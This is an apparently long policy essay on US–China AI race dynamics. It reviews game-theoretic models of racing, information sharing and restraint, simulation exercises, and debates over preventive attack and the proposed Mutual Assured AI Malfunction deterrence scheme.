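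Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that people who favour racing should be the most worried about it, because any superintelligence powerful enough to give its owner a decisive military advantage would also make the race to build it extremely dangerous. Root (2026) similarly finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding accumulating catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

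Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a state would pause out of self-interest. Two states can each race or pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control, which harms both states. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. The model measures the harm in multiples of the value of winning safely, so a harm of 2 is twice as bad as winning is good. Their formulas give these results for two states that start level:

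| Assumptions | Both race if the harm is | Trust decides if the harm is | Both pause if the harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all; racing alone wins 82% of the time | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all; racing alone wins 68% of the time | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize; racing alone wins 82% of the time | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

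Racing becomes less attractive to a state when speed has less effect on who wins, when losing is less bad, or when the state has a large lead. In the winner-takes-all case, a state that would win 95% of the time at equal speed should pause even if its rival races, while the rival should race unless it estimates the harm at more than about 3.9. A state that is far ahead but wrongly thinks it is level may therefore race when it should pause.

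Most people would say that human extinction is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. On the assumptions in the table, both powers should therefore have paused already. Neither has, perhaps because their leaders underrate the danger or think superintelligence is too far off to matter. The model could also be wrong about how governments make decisions.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly recognise the danger. As evidence, they cite polls, a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a pause, and a declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit later that year. This is weak evidence of what governments think in 2026. The Trump administration has since promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", and the polls mostly concern Americans, not China's leaders. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute,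 which published the letter.

### Races in exercises and laboratories

People do not always behave as these models predict, so researchers have run simulated races with human players. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising, held between 2020 and 2024. Most sessions had eight to twelve players in four teams, representing two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams chose policies and research projects, which they could keep secret, and a facilitator decided the outcomes.

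The companies nearly always raced when research was public. They told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to build the most advanced AI together, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy that AI a chance to delay. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

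Many players already knew about the dangers of AI, so ignorance cannot fully explain their choices. But the exercise is poor evidence of how likely a real race is, because its designers built it around a race and players face no real consequences for causing a catastrophe. The facilitators also helped design the game and write the paper, and they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions.

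The exercise has another weakness as evidence about misperception between states. Eight sessions took place online and the rest in Europe, the United States and Singapore, so the players on the Chinese team may have shown how outsiders expect Chinese leaders to behave, and those expectations could be wrong.

Laboratory games are simpler, but behavior in them is easier to measure. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compare language models with people who played the same race in an earlier experiment by Domingos and Han. Two players run rival AI companies. In each round, a safe choice moves a company forward one step and an unsafe choice moves it one and a half. The unsafe choice also earns more in that round, whatever the opponent does. After at least five rounds, the race ends at a random point and the leader wins 100 points. The winner may then lose everything.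 The probability of this rises with the winner's share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

People made unsafe choices 56% of the time in the first five rounds. The seven language models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

In the human experiment, a person's next choice was best predicted by the opponent's previous one. People tended to answer unsafe play with unsafe play, which resembles the spiral in the two-state game. They also took more risks when they were behind. A theoretical model of the game predicted that unsafe play would fall from 98% to about 2% when the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%, but the experiment found no clear difference between those two versions. If officials respond as weakly to the size of a risk as the participants did, better estimates of the danger may change policy less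 than the formal models imply.

But the players were individuals, without the advisers and intelligence agencies that governments have. They also knew their opponent's past moves and position, so they could not misjudge how far their opponent had advanced. The setback harmed only the winner, whereas an AI that escaped control could harm both sides.

The language models are even weaker evidence about states. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Presenting the same game through a different story changed its choices by up to 34 percentage points. A government that used language models to simulate a rival's decisions might see cautious or reckless ones, depending on which model it picked.

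### How racing weakens safety work

A racing state cuts testing first because it feels it cannot spare the time. Suppose each month of testing finds a third of the remaining flaws in a system. After six months, about 9% of the flaws are left, but if fear of a rival cuts testing to two months, about 44% are left. The companies in Intelligence Rising put most of their effort into making AI more capable and hurried to add the missing safety work just before deployment. By then, there may be no time to redesign a system that fails its tests.

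Racing also makes states and firms more secretive, since a rival can catch up by stealing their work. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events in the exercises. A lab that restricts access to its models may also keep out independent testers who would have found a dangerous flaw. Secrecy also hides safety work from the rival, which then sees fewer signs of restraint. Its *p* falls, and it has more reason to race.

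Joint safety research is harder when governments fear each other, because many safety methods also make AI more useful. A technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably, for example, would help an army as well as a safety team, so a government may stop its scientists from sharing it.

Keeping safety discoveries secret can be a serious loss when an accident in either country could harm both. Suppose each country's scientists have an independent 30% chance of discovering how to control a new kind of AI. The chance that both countries will have the method is 51% if they share what they find, but only 9% if they keep it secret.

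These effects are not inevitable. Firms have commercial reasons to make AI reliable, and a race might produce better safety tools along with better models. Abraham and colleagues also note that rushing could cause minor accidents and a public backlash, which would slow the country that rushed. However, a state cannot rely on this, because a major accident could happen first.

### The case that the competition is real

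Many people who expect an AI race do not think it depends on a misunderstanding. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argues that governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see what they stood to gain. He warns that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", and thinks any agreement would be unstable because it would be too easy to break out and race ahead. The post also quotes the writer Hunter Ash, who argues that a state that gives up building AGI cannot retaliate if its rival builds it in secret.

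Kydd also offers theoretical support for this view in *Arms Races and Arms Control*, which models arms races that arise from a real conflict of interest combined with uncertainty. He notes that game theorists have paid less attention to this explanation than to the spiral model or the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The United States and China have real disagreements, including over Taiwan, that would remain even if each saw the other as less hostile.

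Some accept the race and think it could do good. In the same volume as Fearon's essay, Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between states more stable.

Ash's argument is strongest as an argument about trust. According to the LessWrong post, the fear of losing never turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, because that depends on whether racing beats restraint when the rival restrains. This is correct, but fear of losing does raise the trust a state needs. In the post's example, losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. If the chance of losing control is 15% and losing to the rival is as bad as winning is good, a state needs to be more than 63% sure that its rival will pause before it pauses too. If losing to the rival is five times as bad, it needs to be more than 84% sure. Two states could both prefer to pause and still lack that confidence.

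Aschenbrenner's argument assumes that a short lead would bring permanent dominance and that the leader could keep control of what it built, but nobody has established either. Beijing also does not seem to be acting as if a delay of a few months would lose it everything, which counts somewhat against his argument. If he is right about permanent dominance, correcting each government's misperceptions of the other would not stop the race. Convincing both that the technology is more dangerous than they thought might still stop it, because winning would become less attractive.

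## Whether more information makes a race safer

If governments race partly because they misjudge each other, learning more about each other could make the race safer, but in formal models of AI races this depends on the kind of information. Some kinds reduce the risk of a disaster, while others increase it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that several later ones build on. Teams, which could be firms or states, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

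A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.

### What teams do when they know who is ahead

Suppose first that two teams know nothing about either capability, not even their own. Being in the same position, they choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so the cut gains the team ε*es*/μ. But in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, for an average loss of ε/2. The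 gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(2*e*), so both teams choose that level, or 1 if that is lower. For μ = *e* = 1, both choose *s* = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 1/2.

When both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Winning is then worth just under *s* − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to undercut it, up to the maximum of 1. A leader with a large lead can take every precaution, but one with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1 chooses a safety level of only 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance of disaster.

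Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average. For μ = *e* = 1, average safety is therefore 1/3 and the average chance of disaster is 2/3, compared with 1/2 when teams have no information. The general formula in Armstrong and colleagues gives the same answer. The added risk comes from close races, in which the leader can see a rival just behind it and cuts safety to stay ahead.

Real governments know at least something about their own programmes, so complete ignorance is a poor description of secrecy between them. A better one is the model's private case, in which each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, each then chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams gamble and strong ones are careful. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

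| Assumptions | Teams know nothing | Each knows only itself | Everything is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

With μ = *e* = 1, all the extra danger comes from teams learning their own strength, and learning the rival's strength as well adds none on average. Publicity raises the risk further when capability matters more (μ = 2) and reduces it when enmity is lower. The last two columns are the relevant comparison for a government deciding whether to open its labs to a rival, and the model has no general result on whether doing so is safer.

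The last two columns differ because the winner takes large risks in different situations. If each team knows only its own strength, the winner takes large risks only when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. If everything is public, the winner takes large risks when its rival is nearly as strong. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close in strength.

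More competitors raise the risk of disaster in most cases. With five teams and μ = *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 80% if no team knows any team's capability and 83% if all capabilities are public. Lower enmity reduces the risk, and competitors may be able to lower it themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner gives half to causes that all the firms value as much as their own profits, an enmity of 1 has the same effect as an enmity of 0.5. With μ = 1 and public capabilities, the chance of disaster then falls from 67% to 42%. The paper also finds that firms rarely want to back out of the promise once they learn who is ahead, although a winner with enough power might break it.

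### Correcting a mistake about the gap

The teams in this model can be uncertain about capabilities, but they know how likely each one is, so they are never mistaken. The model therefore does not include misperception, though the rule *s* = Δ/*e* gives some idea of the effect of correcting it.

Correcting a leader's mistaken belief about its lead can lower or raise the chance of disaster. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.5 but believes its lead is only 0.1. It chooses a safety of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. If it learned the truth, it would choose 0.5 and the chance would fall to 50%. Now suppose the lead is really 0.1 and the leader believes it is 0.5. It chooses a safety of 0.5, and a follower who knows the truth overtakes it with a safety just under 0.4, so the chance of disaster is about 60%. If the leader learned the truth, it would choose 0.1 and the chance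 would rise to 90%.

Exposing an imaginary gap, like the bomber and missile gaps of the Cold War, should make a race safer. But discovering that a rival is closer than expected, as Americans did when DeepSeek released R1, could make it more dangerous. A government cannot know in advance which of these an exchange of information will lead to.

### How much luck matters

In Armstrong's model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its advantage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply the model to states and add luck. If two states have scores *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub>, the first wins with probability

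*e*<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup> / (*e*<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*mk*<sub>2</sub></sup>),

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 55% of the time if *m* is 2, 65% if it is 6 and 88% if it is 20.

In the main example, which has high enmity, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below. When *m* is low, luck decides most races and cutting corners gains a state little, so close rivals stop doing it even though they can see how close they are. States that know only their own capability change their behaviour more slowly as luck increases, because the winner is usually well ahead and a little more luck hardly affects its chances.

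Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small advantages to matter least in early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and most in the final stages. If they are right, openness is most dangerous when governments are most anxious to know where a rival stands. Governments' beliefs about *m* matter too, since a state that thinks a tiny lead will decide the race has more reason to skip tests. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues responded to excitement about AI by citing a survey in which experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at every job by 2060, but few officials will find that reassuring after three more years of rapid progress.

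The paper also models accidents by the loser that harm both states, as AI accidents could. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them, regardless of what it knows about its rival.

To illustrate the model, Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four historical cases by how much risk the state that was behind took:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
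| **Capabilities private** | Low risk: South Africa's secret nuclear weapons | High risk: the race for long-range missiles |
| **Capabilities public** | High risk: the race into space after Sputnik | Low risk: states that joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The table is weak evidence for the model. In the missile case, the United States was ahead but wrongly believed it was behind, and the model does not account for false beliefs. The United States also responded by building more missiles, which is different from neglecting their safety. South Africa kept its bombs secret to avoid punishment by much stronger powers, so it was hardly in a close race with them.

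A large gap does not always calm a rival, because a desperate state may gamble if it knows how far behind it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a lagging state waits to catch up before using a risky technology if it is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderate. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

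### Watching what a rival does

Each team in these models chooses its level of safety only once, so no team can reward a rival for being careful or respond to one that is not. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competitors that adjust to each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh describe the competitors as firms that care only about profit, but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

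Each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, from 0 for a pause to 1 for racing. Safety research raises the safe level of capability at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below this level. Once the leader passes it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, and α is larger than β.

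Restraint in this model means staying on the safety line. Whether it can last depends on λ, the rate at which racing brings disaster:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing pays both firms even after they allow for the danger. They race, and no agreement to stay on the line lasts.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both firms would be better off on the line, but each will race if it expects the other to. Either outcome can sustain itself.
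- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, restraint can last and constant racing cannot, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing to the line for a while even against a rival that never slows.

The lower limit comes from comparing growth rates. Racing makes capability grow faster by 1 − *g*, and when both firms advance together, each unit of capability raises profits at rate α − β. Racing is worth the danger for both firms only if the resulting extra growth in profits is larger than λ. The upper limit uses α alone because a firm that slows down alone gives up the full benefit of its own progress.

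In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and future profits discounted at a rate of 3, each firm's position is worth 0.40 per unit of its current profit if both hold back and 0.34 if both race. The firms are then in much the same position as two states that would hold back if they trusted each other to do so.

Information matters here because it lets each firm punish the other. A firm stays on the line because its rival would see it speed up and start racing too. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival sees a new model only when its maker deploys it, after a delay *L*. A cheating firm can race unseen for that long and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Its rival can match its speed afterwards but can't close the gap, so the cheating firm keeps its advantage until a disaster happens.

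Their formula gives the value of cheating at different delays, assuming the numbers above and a constant risk. One unit of time is the time a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability.

| Delay before the rival finds out | Value of cheating | Value of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Restraint breaks down when the delay is longer than 0.61. If λ were below the lower limit, restraint would break down however short the delay, and if λ were above the upper limit, it could survive any delay. Mutual racing remains possible at any delay, so between the two limits quick observation makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

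Such delays exist in practice, as with the three-month gap between Anthropic's internal and released models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting independent evaluators track their internal research.

### Slow news and suspected fanatics

Two months earlier, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the same economists studied two firms that each decide when to permanently stop developing AI. The danger comes only from further development, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race always ends by the point where further progress no longer raises profits fast enough to justify the risk. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and, now the only one developing AI, will want to stop too.

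If news that a firm has stopped travels slowly, the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival keeps racing and the danger continues. Both may then race until disaster strikes, although they would have stopped if they could see each other. In one example, if racing brings disaster after a year on average, both firms can remain in the race until then only when the news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. The threshold is this high because stopping safely is worth more than eight times as much as racing, so even a 1 in 16 chance that the rival hears before disaster strikes makes stopping worthwhile.

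Suspicion does much more harm than slow news. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be a fanatic that never stops, whatever the danger. In the same example, with news taking two years, a rational firm always races if it thinks the chance that its rival is also rational is below about 9%. That threshold is very low only because the race is so deadly. If racing brought disaster after 20 months instead of 12, the threshold would be about 38% by their formulas.

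Faster news can even make things worse for a firm that has almost no trust in its rival. Suppose each firm is 8% sure that the other is rational:

- If news takes more than about 28 months, two rational firms can both stop at an agreed time, though they may also both race.
- If it takes between 7 and 28 months, they always race.
- If it takes less than 7 months, a rational firm may be willing to stop first.

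In the middle case, news travels fast enough that each firm would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so an agreement to stop at a set time fails. But the news is still too slow for either firm to risk stopping alone. In the example, this happens only when trust is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster news does not make racing certain again.

Both results depend on the assumption that stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could restart, the threat of doing so might support an earlier stop or might prolong the race. A government could easily reverse a pause in AI development, so *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is the better guide to such a pause, because it lets firms change speed at any time.

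### Safety warnings that speed up a rival

Competitors can also share evidence that AI is dangerous, which should slow the race if they are racing partly because they underestimate the danger. But a lab usually finds a dangerous capability by building a model that has it, so its warning also reveals its progress to competitors.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has verified evidence of danger and decides whether to publish it. Defenders can then protect themselves, for example by repairing software, and a rival decides whether to speed up. In the numerical example, 20% of safety tests find a danger. The lab has reached an advanced stage in 70% of those cases and in 10% of the others, so before any news the rival thinks there is a 22% chance that the lab is advanced.

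At that stage the rival would speed up only if it put the chance at 36% or more. Confirmed danger makes rushing less attractive and raises this threshold to 60%. But publishing a random finding of danger would also raise the rival's estimate to 70%, which is above the new threshold, so the rival would speed up even though it fully believed the warning.

When labs can choose whether to publish a warning, the warning alarms a rival less. Advanced labs have more to lose from a rival's pursuit, so they keep quiet more often. The rival takes this into account and speeds up after only some warnings. Outside rewards for publishing, such as subsidies or good publicity, increase both warnings and pursuit. The table compares the chance of an accident with the 3.6% chance there would be if labs could not warn anyone.

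| Outside reward for a warning | Chance that a public warning speeds up the rival | Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | −0.02 |
| 1.725 | 38% | −0.04 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.02 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.08 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel as well | 8% | −0.16 |

In this model, a lab's voluntary warnings always reduce the risk if it gets no outside reward for publishing them. The lab would suffer from an accident too, so it publishes only if the protection outweighs the harm from a faster rival. With a large reward, it may publish even when the harm is greater. A confidential channel to defenders works much better, even though it reaches fewer of them, because advanced labs can use it without alerting the rival.

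Ding begins with a warning from April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model while defenders repaired the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". OpenAI soon expanded its own cybersecurity programme, but Ding acknowledges that the public record can't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's plans. Anthropic had also published test scores, so OpenAI did not have to infer Anthropic's progress from the warning alone.

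The two companies' December statement about weak cryptography raises the same problem between countries. They told the US government first, which resembles the confidential channel, but by then going public they let every foreign lab know that such discoveries were possible. A Chinese official might respond by replacing vulnerable systems, pushing Chinese labs to find the flaws themselves, or both.

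### Capability, conduct and danger

These results conflict less than they seem to, because competitors learn different things in each model. In Armstrong's race, each team learns about the other's capability, and so how much it could gain by cutting corners, but nothing that would let it adjust its own care to the other's. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each firm learns about the other's conduct and can respond. Evidence of danger gives both sides a reason to hold back, as long as it doesn't reveal too much about who is ahead.

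Real disclosures often mix different kinds of information. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms observe each other's capability and can infer conduct from it, because capability grows only with speed. In reality, a lab might find a better method and advance quickly while keeping its promises, or break a promise and gain little capability. Test scores are therefore a poor way to check restraint. Two states would do better to reveal whether a large training run is under way than how capable the resulting model is, although it is a practical question how far anyone can verify the run without exposing the model's capability.

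Who receives the information also matters. Defenders need to know about a flaw, but a rival does not need to know which lab found it. An evaluator might inspect a lab's best internal model and tell the rival only whether the lab has kept to an agreed pace. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a deal in which the leading state shares some of its technical discoveries and the trailing state agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. The deal can sustain itself, but when the rewards of leading are high, it prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between the two states.

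Observing a competitor's conduct helps only if the observer can respond later. If the next system will settle the race, threatening to start racing later is no deterrent, and the competitors are again playing a game that happens only once. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect knowledge of capabilities to do the most harm in that situation. Both points favour setting up exchanges of information early, while neither side believes it is one training run from winning.

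### Where the models do not fit states

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, both firms know exactly where the safety line is. Governments lack that knowledge and may disagree about where the line is. If Beijing believes a system is safe and Washington does not, Beijing can keep developing it in good faith while Washington believes it has broken a promise. Perfect information about each other's actions would not prevent this, because the two governments disagree about whether the system is dangerous.

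The firms in the model also never get false alarms about violations. In one version, both race forever after either departs from restraint, a rule that would work very badly for governments that rely on imperfect intelligence. With a 2% chance of a false alarm each month, an agreement enforced this way would be more likely than not to collapse within three years. A more forgiving rule would help the agreement survive false alarms but would also let a cheater get further ahead.

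In all of these models, whatever a competitor reveals is true. But states have reasons to bluff about their capabilities, and a warning nobody can verify might be a trick to slow a rival down. A state is also less unified than the single player in a model, so an honest official who does not know what the country's companies have built could give a rival false assurances.

States also differ from firms in what they value. A government that counted the deaths in a disaster, and not just lost profits, would have a higher λ for the same risk, which favours restraint. It might also care less about absolute progress than about its position relative to its rival. In the model, this brings β closer to α, so the lower limit, (1 − *g*)(α − β), falls towards zero. Two such states would both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing at almost any level of danger, but each would still race if it expected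 the other to, unless λ were above the upper limit.

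## Sabotage, preventive attack and mistaken alarms

A state that expects to lose a race may try to stop its rival by force. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, calls this preventive attack in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He means using military force or similar methods, such as cyberattacks, to weaken an adversary before an expected conflict. The targets could include data centres, chip factories, power stations, AI models and the people who build them.

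The motive for a preventive attack comes from what Fearon called the commitment problem. A state with a large lead in AI might promise never to use it against its rival, but by the time it broke that promise, the rival could be too weak to respond. AI Frontiers' essay *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* gives the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by American promises that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes. A state in Russia's position might want to strike early even if it understood its rival's present intentions perfectly.

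### Four beliefs behind an attack

Leaders have a reason to attack if they believe that a rival will soon gain an advantage, that the advantage will be decisive and lasting, that an attack would prevent it, and that they can bear the consequences. Suppose they value escaping domination at 100 points and expect an attack to do them 15 points of harm, including any retaliation. They estimate the probabilities of the first three conditions at 50%, 40% and 50%. The expected benefit of attacking is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 100, or 10 points, which is less than the expected harm, so they hold back. The table shows how much each estimate would have to change, with the others held fixed, for them to attack.

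| Belief | Leaders' estimate | They attack if they put it |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is close to an advantage | 50% | above 75% |
| The advantage would be decisive and lasting | 40% | above 60% |
| An attack would prevent it | 50% | above 75% |
| The cost of attacking | 15 points | below 10 points |

Smaller errors are enough to cause an attack if they all make attacking look more worthwhile. Leaders who estimate the chances at 58%, 46% and 58% value an attack at about 15.5 points and go ahead. Errors in the other direction make leaders less likely to attack but slower to notice a real threat.

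Deniable attacks are the most tempting. If leaders expect to lose only 1 point from a cyberattack because nobody could prove who was behind it, the attack is worth trying whenever its chance of success is above 1 in 20. Mueller likewise warns that when an attacker has little to lose, a low chance of success is little reason to refrain.

The target may not realise how its rival sees the situation. An American official who thinks of a new model as a commercial product might never ask whether leaders in Beijing see it as a step towards permanent domination.

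There may also be no clear moment at which to decide. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that AGI's arrival might be neither sudden nor observable. It also says that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, yet it urges the US government to hold an exercise on when and how to intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Its author, Jacob Stokes, thinks Washington should consider strikes on Chinese data centres if China is about to develop AGI first. This is one analyst's advice, but an official in Beijing who sees the United States as highly centralised could take it for a government plan.

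In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) analyse three scenarios and judge the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. One possible reason is that a state with AGI knows what the technology can do and may expect it to weaken retaliation, whereas a state that is behind has to act on guesses against a stronger opponent. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions. Both versions judge hypothetical cases, so "low" is not a measured frequency.

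Discussing this research, the newsletter Import AI points out that the danger of an attack depends on whether leaders believe in very powerful AI, so explaining the technology to them might help them prepare for it but might also give them a motive to strike.

### Whether AI would undo nuclear deterrence

Fearon thinks that leaders of nuclear-armed states should put the second chance in the table very low. He argues that a rival's AI could undo nuclear deterrence only by making it possible to destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons in one strike or by providing an almost perfect defence against them, and he expects neither.

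To disarm a well-prepared country, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. If the country has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, there is still a 63% chance that at least one survives, and one may be enough to destroy a city. The country can also add decoys, move its launchers at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks.

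Missile defences have a different weakness, since a country could deliver nuclear weapons without missiles, for example by smuggling small devices across a border or releasing underwater drones near a port. Fearon notes that American missile defence seems to have been one reason Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. He also points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. It would remain so even if an AI boom made its rivals far richer.

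Fearon's suggested safeguards include protecting nuclear communications with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. The cryptographic flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are a reason to rely less on the encryption, though they do not show that any nuclear system is vulnerable. The printed codes do not depend on the same mathematics. Fearon admits he has no answer if AI learns to control the minds of a country's leaders, but he considers this fanciful. He also accepts that if AI weakened a country's nuclear forces, the country's efforts to restore them could themselves be dangerous.

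Even if Fearon is right, leaders might not believe him. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what decision-makers expect AI to do than on what it can do. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that in a crisis, even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quick to attack.

Kreps is more worried about the time before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do and how they will react. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten the period before AGI. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate how a rival might interpret a blockade or a threat, and similar forecasts on both sides might prevent misunderstandings.

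Much of this depends on Kreps's assumption that governments can see enough of each other's progress, for example through published tests and the scale of training. She concedes that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival keeps secrets. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed is itself dangerous, because competitors cut corners and events move too fast for governments. Events since then do not favour Kreps's argument. AI advanced quickly in 2026, but the leading American companies kept their best models private, and by the end of the year China had to guess at more of what those companies could do.

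Accurate knowledge of a rival's progress could also make an attack more likely. If a government learned for certain that its rival was three months from superintelligence, it would have a stronger reason to strike, unless it also accepted Fearon's argument that superintelligence would not be decisive.

### The proposal to deter by sabotage

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed using the fear of attack to slow the AI race. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could still retaliate and destroy it. Under MAIM, each state threatens to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. It could launch cyberattacks on data centres or even, as Delaney describes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI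 Deterrence*, physical strikes on the chips and power supplies needed for training.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, break the reasoning into steps. The first country to build superintelligence could dominate the world, so China would rather risk war than let the United States build it first. The United States would rather limit its AI development than fight China, so both countries would settle for restraint. The same logic applies with the roles reversed.

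A state might also threaten sabotage because it fears its rival will lose control of an AI. In the models of racing, this fear gave states a reason to hold back. But holding back does not protect a state from an accident in its rival's country, so the more seriously it takes the danger, the more reason it has to stop its rival by force.

Sabotage might also become routine instead of remaining a threat. Root's simplest model of the race is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the United States and China the highest economic growth, but both choose sabotage. Adding the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable. MAIM works only if attacking would harm the attacker enough that both sides prefer to leave it as a threat.

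### Whether anyone can see the line

Deterrence works only if the threatened state knows which actions would provoke an attack and the threatening state can see when they happen. With nuclear weapons, both can recognise a launch. Wildeford and Delaney find no equivalent in AI development, where a state can advance in steps so small that none seems worth a war. It could also hide its data centres or spread training over many sites. Even if a rival could see the whole project, it might not know how dangerous the resulting system was.

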